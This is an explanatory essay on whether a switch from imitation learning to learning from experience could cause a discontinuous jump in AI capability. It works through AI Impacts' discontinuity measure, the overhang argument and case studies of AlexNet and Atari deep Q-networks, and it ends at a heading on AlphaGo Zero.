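# Whether a switch from imitation to learning from experience could cause a jump in AI capability

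## What a jump in AI progress is and why a change of training method might cause one

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly by imitating text that people wrote and by practising tasks for a reward. Imitation came first, and most of what these models know still comes from it. Some researchers expect practice to become the main source, and a few of them expect this change to make AI far more capable within months. Whether that could happen depends partly on how the two methods work and partly on how often technologies jump ahead of their past trends.

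### Imitation, practice and compute

Imitation learning means training a system to reproduce human examples. For a language model, each example is a stretch of text with the next piece hidden. Given "Water boils at a hundred", the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make "degrees", the word the human writer used, slightly more probable. Developers repeat this over trillions of words in a first stage called pretraining, which has historically been the largest part of building a language model.

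Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts, so it needs no human solution to copy. The model receives a problem, say 17 × 24, and writes several complete attempts, which researchers call rollouts. A checking program compares each final answer with the correct one, 408, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The training program then makes the choices in the rewarded attempts more likely. Researchers call a reward verifiable when it comes from an automatic check, such as comparing answers, running software tests or checking a proof.

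Learning is experience-driven when most of the data comes from the system's own actions. A game-playing program can generate that data by playing against copies of itself (self-play). Another method, expert iteration, uses search or repeated sampling to find better answers than the model usually gives, trains the model on them, and repeats the process.

Both methods use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that chips carry out during training. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from doing a million times (six orders of magnitude) more pretraining, with much the same procedure. After GPT-4, the leading developers turned instead to large amounts of RL on models they had already pretrained. This was a paradigm switch, a change in the main method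 or architecture that the field scales up.

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that the switch should go much further, because imitation alone probably cannot produce superhuman ability in many important fields. (Silver led the work on the Go program AlphaGo at Google DeepMind; Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on RL.) In mathematics, coding and science, they write, developers have nearly exhausted the human data good enough to improve a strong system, and that data cannot include theorems nobody has discovered. Relying on human judges of a model's answers also limits the model, since judges will not reward a good idea that they fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton propose that systems act in the world over months or years and learn from measurable consequences, such as a student's exam results or the strength of a new material.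 As an early step in this direction, they cite the theorem-prover AlphaProof, which started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by humans and generated a hundred million more.

Silver and Sutton are predicting a higher ceiling here, not a sudden jump. They call the transition "imminent" and expect rapid progress, but they give no date, do not estimate the size of any step, and make no comparison with the earlier trend. They also expect a "natural brake" on learning from physical experience, because a drug trial, for example, cannot be rushed. However, one sentence of the essay states their belief that today's technology, with the right algorithms, is already a powerful enough foundation. If so, what is missing is a method rather than hardware, which is a starting point for arguing that a jump could happen.

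### How to measure a jump

The measure used here comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical cases by a research group that studies the likely course of AI. A discontinuity, in its definition, is abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would have suggested, and its size is the number of years by which the progress came early:

**size in years = (new score − score the trend predicted) ÷ earlier yearly gain**

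AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives a worked example. Five years ago the record was 600 units and rising by two units a year. A new machine now reaches 800. On the earlier trend, the record would now be 610. The machine is 190 units above that, a discontinuity of 95 years at the earlier rate of progress.

The group calls a discontinuity of between ten and a hundred years moderate, and one of a hundred years or more large. It adds the word "robust" when a researcher judges that the new point clearly breaks with a well-established trend. That judgement matters because the size of a discontinuity can depend heavily on which trend is assumed. The steamship *Great Eastern* of the 1850s was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were expected to grow linearly or exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if a hyperbola is fitted to the same history.

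Many measures in AI grow by a constant factor each year, not a constant amount. For these, the same formula applies to logarithms, so the size of a discontinuity in years is the logarithm of (new score ÷ predicted score) divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. According to Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*, the best estimates are that the compute needed to reach a given level of pretraining performance falls about threefold a year. Against that trend, a method that made training ten times more efficient overnight would be a discontinuity of 2.1 years, and one that made it a hundred times more efficient would be a discontinuity of 4.2 years. A ten-year discontinuity would take an improvement of about 59,000 times. Because an advance could easily transform the industry and still fall short of ten years, a discontinuity of two or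 three years is already worth reporting in AI.

Under this formula, AI Impacts counts no discontinuity if a trend stalls and then makes up all the missing progress at once. Silver and Sutton argue that progress from human data is slowing. A switch to learning from experience that only restored the old pace after a stall would look dramatic at the time, but it would not count as a discontinuity.

Discussions of a "jump" often confuse a one-time rise in level, a lasting change in the rate of progress, and progress that is fast but on trend. The *Great Eastern* was a one-time rise in ship size. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and apparently no one built a larger one for some forty years. The printing press is better described as a change of rate. Book production in Western Europe had been doubling every 104 years and afterwards doubled every 43, with no single leap that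 stands out from the noise. A ninefold fall over two years in the compute needed for a given result would be startling in most industries, but it is exactly on trend if that compute was already falling threefold each year.

In practice, a jump in level and a change in the rate of progress tend to happen together. In 1987 a new ceramic superconductor put the record temperature for superconduction 140 years ahead of its trend, and the rate of improvement rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, found sharp changes of rate in 15 of 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that someone should check. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect further fast progress.

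### The argument from overhang

An overhang is a plentiful existing resource that a new method can use at once. Writers on AI use the word loosely. In AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, it means that enough chips to run many powerful systems already exist when the software is first written, so the first such system soon has many copies. The entry *Computing Overhang* on the forum LessWrong applies the term to new algorithms that use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones. A 2023 post, *Taboo “compute overhang”*, recommends avoiding the term or defining it as how far developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. This last definition best suits a change of method, because a new method typically starts with a small fraction of the compute that the old one uses.

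Applied to a switch from imitation to experience, the argument runs as follows.

1. Someone finds a way of learning from experience that turns compute into capability much better than imitation does, or in areas that imitation cannot reach.
2. The chips, data centres and training software that developers built for imitation already exist, at a scale far beyond anything the new method has used.
3. Pretrained models give the new method a running start.
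4. Developers therefore scale the method up in months by an amount that would otherwise have taken years, and capability rises with it.

For a new training method to cause a jump, its advantage has to appear suddenly. If it emerges through a series of small improvements, developers will shift compute to the new method gradually and progress will stay on trend. Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* describes reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, as the result of pushing an already promising idea 10 or 100 times harder. Continual learning, in which a model would update itself after noticing its own failures, would take a far less predictable invention. Such an invention is a better candidate for causing a jump, but nobody can count on it happening.

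The existing hardware has to suit the new method and be available for it. RL uses much of its compute to generate rollouts, and it needs a supply of tasks and checks as well as chips. A company that can afford a much larger training run may still lack the capacity to carry it out. In *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020), Andy Jones argued that GPT-3, whose training had cost an estimated $5 million in compute, would set off projects a hundred times larger within months, since Google, Amazon and Microsoft could easily afford $1 billion. He also listed possible obstacles, including the difficulty of linking 500,000 chips instead of 500, gains that level off with scale, and the supply of chips. GPT-3 had used the equivalent of about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales, so several companies attempting a hundredfold increase could have bought up everything available. GPT-4 came out in March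 2023, nearly three years after GPT-3.

A new method gets a running start only if it can build on a pretrained model. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 5% and 64 attempts, that chance is 96%, and RL has a success to reinforce. With p at one in a million, it is 0.006%, and the model practises for a very long time without a reward. (Researchers report the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct as pass@k.) The pretrained prior, meaning the knowledge and habits that a model brings from pretraining, makes p high enough for RL to find successes to reinforce, and a method that starts from a blank network lacks this advantage.

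Finally, more compute has to keep increasing capability. Suppose that returns are log-linear, so each tenfold increase in compute raises the score by the same amount. Suppose also that compute for RL would ordinarily have grown fourfold a year, but an overhang lets developers multiply it by 1,000 almost at once. They would get the gain from three tenfold increases and skip about five years of growth in compute (log 1,000 ÷ log 4). After that, the overhang would be gone and growth would again depend on new chips. This argument alone therefore implies a one-time rise in capability, and a lasting change in the rate of progress would need another cause. Practice also has to be fast, which is plausible for problems that a computer can check in seconds but much less so for laboratory experiments.

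The ingredients of this argument are older than language models. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of a chapter from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, lists three: a last key insight that arrives when much else is ready, hardware that a project can buy, and the whole of human writing for a machine to read. Commenters asked why a system would reach human level without already having used cheap hardware or read most of the internet. They were largely right about the internet, since language models first became capable through pretraining on its text. One reader replied that the ability to use a resource might itself appear suddenly, but conceded that an overhang of unused resources could not explain that sudden ability. An overhang can therefore enlarge a jump, but something else has to start it.

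### How often technologies jump

If the argument describes something common, history should contain many examples. AI Impacts examined 38 trends from 21 areas of technology and found ten events that caused a large, robust discontinuity, and 53 whose effects were smaller or less clear. The best-known example is nuclear weapons, which represented about 7,000 years of progress in energy released per weight of explosive. Twelve of the trends, or 32%, contained at least one large, robust discontinuity. AI Impacts had picked trends that looked likely to jump, so 32% is something like an upper limit for technology in general. The two AI trends in the set, chess programs and image recognition, had no discontinuity of more than ten years of progress.

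*A prior for technological discontinuities*, a post on LessWrong, gives a separate, lower estimate. It finds "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies and guesses that perhaps four would pass AI Impacts' stricter test.

The implications of these counts for AI depend on whether one converts them into a rate per year or per unit of progress. Grace puts the average chance of a discontinuity in each trend at about 0.1% per year, or roughly 1% over a decade. Around 14% of all the progress in these trends, however, came from large, robust discontinuities. The 14% is probably the better guide for a field that progresses a lot in a few years, because the yearly figure includes centuries in which very little happened, but both figures are subject to the same biased selection. Grace concluded that large discontinuities are more common than she had thought, "though still not that common".

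Some of the ten events also arose from something like an overhang. Aeroplane speeds had been rising faster than ship speeds for years, but no aeroplane could compete for the Atlantic record until one had a range of about 1,600 miles. When two British airmen made the first non-stop crossing in 1919, they travelled around four times as fast as the best passenger liner, so years of ordinary progress showed up in the record all at once. Learning from experience could cause a similar jump if it achieves almost nothing with a weak pretrained model but a great deal with a strong one. In the similar case of the intercontinental missile, Grace observes that someone watching the underlying trends could plausibly have seen the jump coming.

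The general frequency of jumps would matter less if there were a strong reason to think AI is special. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews the arguments that it is. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can match people across most intellectual work.) The group found none of the arguments convincing but called the question open, and it wrote the page before finishing its historical count of jumps.

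AI Impacts' reply to the argument from hardware bears most directly on a change of training method. It argued that if extra hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it by the time they got near AGI. A jump would follow only if extra hardware suddenly became that useful, and AI Impacts knew of no reason to expect this unless intelligence rests on a single simple algorithm that no one has found yet. The researcher Steven Byrnes forecasts a sharp takeoff from roughly such a discovery. AI Impacts' answer to this possibility is that people have discovered many simple things before, and large jumps have still been rare.

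The ease of copying software doesn't help the case for a jump either. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines, but it replaces players that were only slightly worse. AI Impacts also expects investment to smooth out the value of an advance. If a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 metres a second, manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times more to reach that speed, and buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price. This argument is strong when every large laboratory already funds the method, but weaker for an overhang of the kind Jones described, where nobody has noticed that the better gun is possible.

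AI Impacts had also heard the claim that AlphaZero, the program that taught itself several board games within hours, was a discontinuity, but had not investigated it. It said it would think a jump around AGI more likely if it found at least one substantial discontinuity in recent AI progress, on a measure that people had already been working to improve.

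## AlexNet in 2012: neural networks on graphics processors

AlexNet, an image-recognition program by three researchers at the University of Toronto, won a contest in 2012 by such a wide margin that most of the field dropped its existing methods within two years. AlexNet learned from photographs that people had labelled, so it was an example of imitation learning, not learning from experience. But it is still a fair test of the argument from overhang, because it was a paradigm switch and the new method could use hardware and data that already existed.

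### The contest and its early winners

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge began in 2010. Its organisers, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, describe the rules in a 2014 paper of the same name. Each team received about 1.2 million photographs, each with one label from 1,000 categories, and then had to label at least 100,000 new ones. A program could offer five labels per photograph, because a picture often shows several objects and only one counted as correct. The main score, the top-5 error, was the share of photographs for which the correct label was not among the five.

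The leading programs of 2010 and 2011 worked in stages, most of them designed by hand. An early stage summarised each small patch of the picture, for example by the directions of the edges in it. The next stage combined these summaries into one long list of numbers for the whole picture. Only the last stage learned from the labels, by finding a boundary between pictures in a category and pictures outside it. A team led by the electronics company NEC won in 2010 with an error of 28.2%, and Xerox's European research centre won in 2011 with 25.8%.

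Most vision researchers thought this was the only sensible way to work. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall in a prologue to the 2017 reprint of their AlexNet paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), that the leading vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, because it used them. The reviewers complained that such a network gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

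### How AlexNet worked

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up the outputs of units in the layer below, giving some more weight than others, and passes a result to the layer above. AlexNet took the raw colour values of an image's pixels and produced a probability for each of the 1,000 categories, with no hand-designed stages in between.

AlexNet had eight layers of adjustable weights. The first five were convolutional, meaning that each layer slides a set of small filters across the whole image, so it can recognise a pattern learned in one part of the image in any other part. The last three layers combined the results into a decision. The network had 650,000 units and 60 million weights. During training, a procedure called backpropagation calculated how much each weight had contributed to a wrong answer, and the program adjusted the weights accordingly. Krizhevsky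 and colleagues ran the 1.2 million photographs through the network about 90 times, which took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580s, consumer graphics cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. The network was too big for one card, so they put half on each and let the cards exchange data only at certain layers.

Almost all of this was known already. In the 1980s, several groups had discovered that backpropagation could train more than one layer of a network, although networks with many layers were very hard to train with the data and computers of the time. LeCun had used convolutional networks to read handwritten digits. According to the Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), a Swiss laboratory had trained a convolutional network, DanNet, on graphics chips and won four image-recognition contests with it in 2011, though on smaller datasets.

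AlexNet also used two recent techniques. The first was a type of unit that outputs zero for any negative input and passes positive inputs through unchanged. In a small test, a network with these units trained six times faster than one with a traditional type of unit. The second was dropout, which Hinton's group had published earlier the same year. It switched off a random half of the units in two of the layers at each training step, so that no unit could rely too heavily on particular others. The network's less familiar design details made only a modest difference. One reduced the top-5 error by 1.2 percentage points and another by 0.3. Most of the advance came from running a mostly familiar method at a much larger scale, with software that made this practical.

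### The unused chips and photographs

Graphics chips are designed to draw video game scenes by doing huge numbers of similar calculations in parallel, and training a neural network takes the same kind of arithmetic. In 2007, Nvidia released CUDA, a system for programming its chips to do other work. In 2009, Fei-Fei Li's group at Stanford completed ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used in the contest, which Hsu describes as several orders of magnitude larger than any earlier image dataset. Both parts of the overhang, the chips and the data, were therefore in place before the first contest, but the leading teams spent two years making small improvements to hand-designed systems.

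The photographs were probably the scarcer of the two. In an epilogue to the reprint, Krizhevsky and colleagues call the dataset "the essential missing ingredient". Even with 1.2 million examples, their network tended to memorise the training pictures instead of learning general patterns, so they had to make more examples by cropping and mirroring the pictures.

The case also shows how an overhang can persist in a competitive field. Investment can smooth out progress only if people see the value of an advance beforehand, and most experts didn't believe this one had any. One student spent about a year adjusting and retraining AlexNet on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house, after a fellow student who expected neural networks to improve with more data persuaded him to try.

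Still, someone following the relevant research could have predicted AlexNet's result, because DanNet had already shown that convolutional networks on graphics chips could win contests. The ImageNet record improved suddenly partly because nobody had previously entered a strong network of this kind, much as the record for crossing the Atlantic did when aeroplanes first had the range to compete.

### How far ahead of the trend AlexNet was

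AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* applies the discontinuity formula to the contest results. The winning error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, or 2.4 percentage points. The same improvement the next year would have brought it to 23.4%. AlexNet's error in 2012 was 16.4%, 7 points lower than that. Dividing 7 by 2.4 gives a discontinuity of 2.9 years of progress at the earlier pace.

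A straight line is a poor model for an error rate, because going from 50% to 49% is much easier than going from 2% to 1%. AI Impacts therefore repeats the calculation and finds a discontinuity of about four years using the logarithm of the error and about six years using its reciprocal (1 ÷ error). It concludes that AlexNet was not a jump of more than ten years on any of these measures. A variant of AlexNet with extra training on the full ImageNet collection had an error rate of 15.3%, but using that figure only raises the largest estimate to about seven years.

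This verdict depends on only one year of earlier progress. With just two earlier results, we can't tell whether an improvement of 2.4 points was typical, and AI Impacts itself calls the shape of the earlier trend "entirely ambiguous".

The runner-up in 2012 gives some idea of how much this matters. It was the best of the hand-designed systems, and it scored 26.2%, slightly worse than the winner of the year before. Over the two years from 2010, then, the best hand-designed entry improved by only one point a year on average. The size of AlexNet's lead changes a great deal if that was the true rate of progress:

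| Measure of progress | Lead, using the 2010–2011 trend | Lead over the 2012 runner-up, at the average rate for 2010–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2.9 years | 9.8 years |
| Logarithm of the error | 4.1 years | 12.7 years |
| Reciprocal of the error | 5.7 years | 16.9 years |

AI Impacts' method leaves out the runner-up because it extrapolates only from earlier years. That is reasonable, since a forecaster in 2011 could not have known the runner-up's result. But including that one data point changes whether AlexNet's lead exceeds ten years on two of the three measures. The contest results support a lead of at least a few years and cannot rule out one of more than ten.

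Changes to the test are a smaller problem. The organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories between 2010 and 2011, and more the year after, so the winning scores come from slightly different tests. Krizhevsky and colleagues also ran a version of their network on the original 2010 test photographs. Its error rate was 17.0%, against 25.7% for the best previously published method. Using those figures, the three calculations give leads of 2.5, 3.5 and 4.8 years, not far from AI Impacts' results.

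### What happened after 2012

Other teams copied the method almost at once, helped by the code for graphics chips that the Toronto group had published. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the vast majority of entries in 2013 used deep convolutional networks, and by 2014 nearly every team had switched to them. In 2013, nine teams beat AlexNet's 16.4% error rate using only the contest's training data.

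The winning error kept falling quickly. The figures below come from Russakovsky and colleagues for the years up to 2014, *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) for 2015, and the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) for 2017. By 2017, the organisers had retired this part of the contest.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Reduction since the previous row |
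|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 47% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 37% (over two years) |

The usual human benchmark for this task, an error rate of 5.1%, comes from one person who practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 from the test set. A second person, who practised on only 100, got 12.0% wrong. For untrained people, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) uses the median error rate of 19% from an informal trial with five volunteers. On its timeline, image classifiers took more than 14 years to reach the untrained level, which AlexNet passed in 2012, and then only three years to pass the trained level.

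*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), from a team at Microsoft Research, reported an error of 4.94% in February 2015 and claimed the first published result below the human figure. *Batch Normalization* (2015) reported 4.82% the same month. The textbook instead credits ResNet, which came out in December. That is wrong on the published numbers but partly defensible, because the human score was based on 1,500 photographs and has a margin of error of about 1.1 points. The February results were therefore effectively tied with the human score, while ResNet's 3.57% was clearly better.

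None of this meant that computers could see better than people in general, as *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* points out. More than a third of the better annotator's mistakes involved fine distinctions, such as those between breeds of dog, and about a quarter came from not realising that the right category was on the list.

### A jump in level or a change of rate

Progress clearly sped up, at least compared with the one earlier year on record. The winning error fell by 9% in the year before AlexNet and by an average of 40% a year from 2012 to 2015, which is nearly six times as fast on a logarithmic scale.

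Whether there was also a separate jump in level depends on the scale. There was one in percentage points, since AlexNet cut the record error rate by 9.4 points and no later winner cut it by more than five. But AlexNet's proportional reduction, 36%, was smaller than GoogLeNet's or ResNet's. On a logarithmic scale, the record error rate starts falling much faster in 2012 and then continues at roughly the new pace, with no obvious step. One result a year is too few to distinguish a small jump from the start of a faster trend.

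An overhang on its own should produce a one-time gain, so the faster progress after 2012 needs a further explanation. One reason is that researchers still had plenty of hardware left to use. One AlexNet network took 10 to 12 card-days to train (two cards for five or six days). The largest network in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* took three to four weeks on eight newer cards, or 168 to 224 card-days, which is roughly 14 to 22 times as much. A company like Microsoft could still easily afford eight cards. But researchers could not use more of the contest's training photographs, because AlexNet had already used all of them and the set did not change afterwards.

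More people were also working on the problem. The contest attracted 24 teams in 2013, more than in the previous three years combined, and 36 in 2014.

But more chips and more people would not have been enough without new ideas. The obvious way to use extra compute was to add layers, and by early 2015 this had stopped helping. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, a 30-layer network had a top-5 error of 16.6%, worse than the 13.3% of a similar 14-layer network. Ten months later, Kaiming He and colleagues overcame this problem by having each group of layers learn only a correction to its input, so that a group with nothing useful to add could pass the input on unchanged. They trained networks of up to 152 layers this way and won the 2015 contest.

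## Deep Q-networks in 2013–2015: one learning program for many Atari games

A year after AlexNet, researchers at DeepMind, a London company that Google soon bought, trained the same kind of neural network to play video games by trial and error. The games were for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. The program, called the deep Q-network (DQN), received only the screen and the score, with no human play to copy. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes it as a major step for reinforcement learning because it chose joystick moves from raw pixels, without hand-designed features.

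### How Q-learning works

DQN builds on Q-learning, an algorithm from 1989. The value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the total reward a player can expect after taking action a in situation s and playing as well as possible from then on. After every move, the program corrects its estimate of that value:

**Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]**

Here r is the reward from the move, and s′ is the situation it led to. max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value the program currently gives to any action a′ in that situation. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate α sets the size of each correction.

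Suppose a program playing Space Invaders values firing at 5. It fires, hits an alien for a reward of 1, and values the best action on the next screen at 6. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. The old estimate was 1.4 below the target, so the program raises it by a tenth of the difference, to 5.14. Over many updates, the value of a reward spreads backwards to the earlier moves that made it possible.

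In a very simple game, the program could keep all these values in a table, but Atari games have far too many possible screens, so DQN estimates the values with a neural network. The network takes the last four frames, which together show how things are moving, and outputs one value for each joystick action. The program usually plays the action with the highest value but sometimes plays a random one, in case it finds something better.

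### Why neural networks had been unstable

Researchers had tried this combination before, and many had come to distrust it. In the early 1990s, a program called TD-Gammon reached a superhuman level at backgammon with a small network and self-play, but attempts to do the same in chess, Go and checkers went less well. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) recount in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that many researchers concluded backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice force a program to explore. Others had shown that Q-learning with a neural network could diverge, meaning that its estimates grow without limit instead of settling. Most of the field went back to linear methods, which multiply each feature of the screen by an adjustable weight and add up the results.

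Part of the trouble is that successive frames of a game are nearly identical, so a network that learns from them in order keeps adjusting to the same scene. The program's behaviour also determines the data it learns from. If it starts to favour moving left, it soon has little data about anything else. Finally, the network being trained also produces the target for its updates. Raising the estimate for one screen tends to raise it for the similar screen that follows, which raises the target again.

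To deal with the first two problems, the DeepMind team used experience replay, a technique from 1993. DQN stored its most recent million frames and trained on small random batches of them, so each batch mixed scenes from many different moments in its training. It could also learn from the same experience several times. For the third problem, the team's 2015 version added a target network, a frozen copy of the main network that supplied the values for the target. After thousands of updates, the program replaced it with a fresh copy.

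Neither technique guarantees that learning will converge, but Mnih and colleagues saw no divergence in any of their 2013 experiments. Performance fell severely when the team switched off replay, according to *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015), DeepMind's summary of the later work.

### Results on 49 games

The 2013 version played seven games. It beat all earlier methods on six of them and an expert human player on three. In February 2015, the team published results for 49 games in the journal *Nature*. DQN beat earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of them, and on 29 it reached at least 75% of the level of a professional games tester. That percentage comes from a scale on which random play is 0% and the tester is 100%:

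**100 × (DQN's score − random score) ÷ (tester's score − random score)**

Later descriptions sometimes overstate this result. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), a critique of AI from cognitive science, credits DQN with human-level performance or better on 29 games, but on some of those games DQN only passed 75% of the human tester's score. It outscored the tester on 23 games, or 47%, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of researchers, correctly reports the 47% figure.

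The team used the same network design and settings for every game but trained a new network from scratch for each one. The learning program therefore worked across many games, although each trained network could play only the game it was trained on.

DQN barely learned on some games. *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Machado and colleagues, 2015) lists scores that put DQN at 6% of the tester's level on Frostbite, 2.5% on Private Eye and 0% on Montezuma's Revenge. The last two have sparse rewards, meaning that a player may need hundreds of actions to score the first points. DQN explored by making random moves, and Q-learning has no value to pass back to earlier moves until the program has found a reward. If the first points needed just ten particular moves in a row, with 18 actions available each time, random play would find them about once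 in 3.6 trillion tries.

### The unused resources

Q-learning, experience replay and convolutional networks were all at least two decades old. AlexNet was new, and Mnih and colleagues used its code for graphics chips directly. They cropped the Atari screen to a square only because the code required square images. They also made a version of the overhang argument, writing that since TD-Gammon had beaten the best human players 20 years earlier, it was natural to wonder what two decades of better hardware could add.

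Graphics chips made DQN much faster to train. Liang and colleagues ran it on an ordinary processor at about 20 frames a second, and they cite a speed of 330 with a graphics chip. DeepMind trained each network on 200 million frames, which would take nearly four months on the ordinary processor and a week with the graphics chip. Training on a single game therefore took no more graphics-chip time than training AlexNet.

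DQN's training data was easier to get than AlexNet's because it came from an emulator, a program that reproduces the old console on a modern computer. Nobody had to label the frames, and the emulator could generate as many as researchers had time to run.

### Whether it was a jump

The discontinuity formula doesn't work here because there was almost no earlier trend. Researchers had only recently started using Atari games as a standard test. The 2013 paper compares DQN with two earlier linear methods, the second a refinement of the first. If we count the improvement from the first to the second as one year of progress, DQN was about two years ahead on Q*bert and about 200 years ahead on Breakout. On Space Invaders, the second method scored slightly lower than the first, so the formula gives no answer.

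Liang and colleagues point out that the linear methods in DeepMind's 2015 comparison had trained on far less data than DQN. They built a simpler program than DQN, a linear one called Blob-PROST, and gave it the same amount of practice, 200 million frames per game. Blob-PROST finds patches of a single colour on the screen and records how far apart they are, both within one frame and between the current frame and one from a moment earlier. It learns a weight for each of these facts. On an ordinary processor, it ran at 280 to 1,500 frames a second.

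| Game | Best earlier linear method | Blob-PROST (average of 24 runs) | DQN (one run) | Human tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 6 | 47 | 401 | 32 |
| Pong | −17 | 20 | 19 | 9 |
| Star Gunner | 1,070 | 1,228 | 57,997 | 10,250 |
| Frostbite | 217 | 3,390 | 328 | 4,335 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 259 | 778 | 0 | 4,367 |
| Private Eye | 684 | 33 | 1,788 | 69,571 |

Blob-PROST's middle run beat DQN on 21 of the 49 games, and its best run beat DQN on 32. The middle run reached 75% of the tester's level on 20 games, while DQN reached that level on 29. Liang and colleagues conclude that their program is competitive with DQN but probably slightly worse overall.

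A closer comparison is difficult because DeepMind reported only one training run per game. It also tested the network every four million frames and used the best version, which could hide later drops in performance. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015) rebuilt DQN, and its version beat the original scores on five of nine games but got less than half the original score on two others.

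Blob-PROST shows that much of DQN's lead over earlier methods did not depend on deep networks or graphics chips. But it came two years after the first DQN, and its designers copied what they thought made DQN's network work, such as its use of relative position and movement. Nobody had found those features before DQN, so Blob-PROST is weak evidence that linear methods would have made the same gains without DQN to copy.

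Extra practice also doesn't explain the 2013 results as easily. That version trained on 10 million frames, or about 46 hours of play. The main linear benchmark trained on 5,000 games, which is about the same amount of play if a game lasts a little over half a minute. The 2013 DQN also had higher average scores than Blob-PROST on four of the DQN's seven games, even though Blob-PROST trained on 20 times as many frames, but the two teams' test conditions differed.

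DQN was therefore well ahead of anything published at the time, but less far ahead of what a well-designed simple program could have achieved on the same games. Its more lasting advantage was that nobody had to design the features. Blob-PROST's hand-designed features rely on the flat, single-coloured shapes of early video games, while convolutional networks, which DQN used, had already worked on photographs.

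### The hardest games took until 2020

Some of the early failures turned out to be easier to overcome than they had seemed. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* uses Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes, as an example of a game that requires planning over many steps. But Blob-PROST, which does no planning, averaged 78% of the tester's level on it. The critique also reports that improved versions of DQN soon reached 83% and then 96%.

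Progress on games with sparse rewards took much longer. In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, Hosu and Rebedea (2016) made substantial progress on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye by starting the program from saved points in games that people had played. This avoids the search for a first reward, but it reintroduces human data.

*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first program to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of a slightly larger standard set. The best earlier programs had beaten it on 51 and 52 games, and often learned nothing on the rest. Agent57 adds a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, which encourages exploration when the score does not change. A second mechanism adjusts how much the program explores and how heavily it discounts later rewards. This matters in Skiing, where the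 only reward comes at the end of the run and includes a penalty for each missed gate. Agent57 appeared a little over six years after the first DQN paper.

It also took far more practice. According to *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), Agent57's final scores came after 90 billion frames per game, equivalent to about 48 years of continuous play and 450 times what DQN had used. Researchers were thus still finding uses for more emulator time five years after the *Nature* paper. Later methods needed much less. On the game Alien, the 2022 paper's program scored about 41,000 after 200 million frames, while DQN had scored about 3,100 with the same amount of practice. (The comparison is rough, because the standard test conditions changed in between.)

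### Learning slowly from cheap practice

People need far less practice than any of these programs. DQN's 200 million frames amount to about 924 hours of play per game, almost 500 times as much as the human player had. The 2024 survey still listed beating human novices on half the Atari games after 20 minutes of practice as a milestone for researchers to forecast. The comparison is a little unfair, since a person who picks up Breakout already knows how a ball bounces off a wall, as Kumaran and Hassabis note. DQN had no pretrained knowledge and had to learn even that from the pixels.

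For Atari, this inefficiency hardly mattered. With a graphics chip, DQN could play at more than five times normal speed, and losing a game did no harm. The case is good evidence that learning from experience can spread quickly across many tasks once someone finds a stable method. This applies where practice is fast, failure is harmless, and random play sometimes earns a reward. The case is much weaker evidence about slow physical tasks such as laboratory work.

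## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: from imitating human players to self-play

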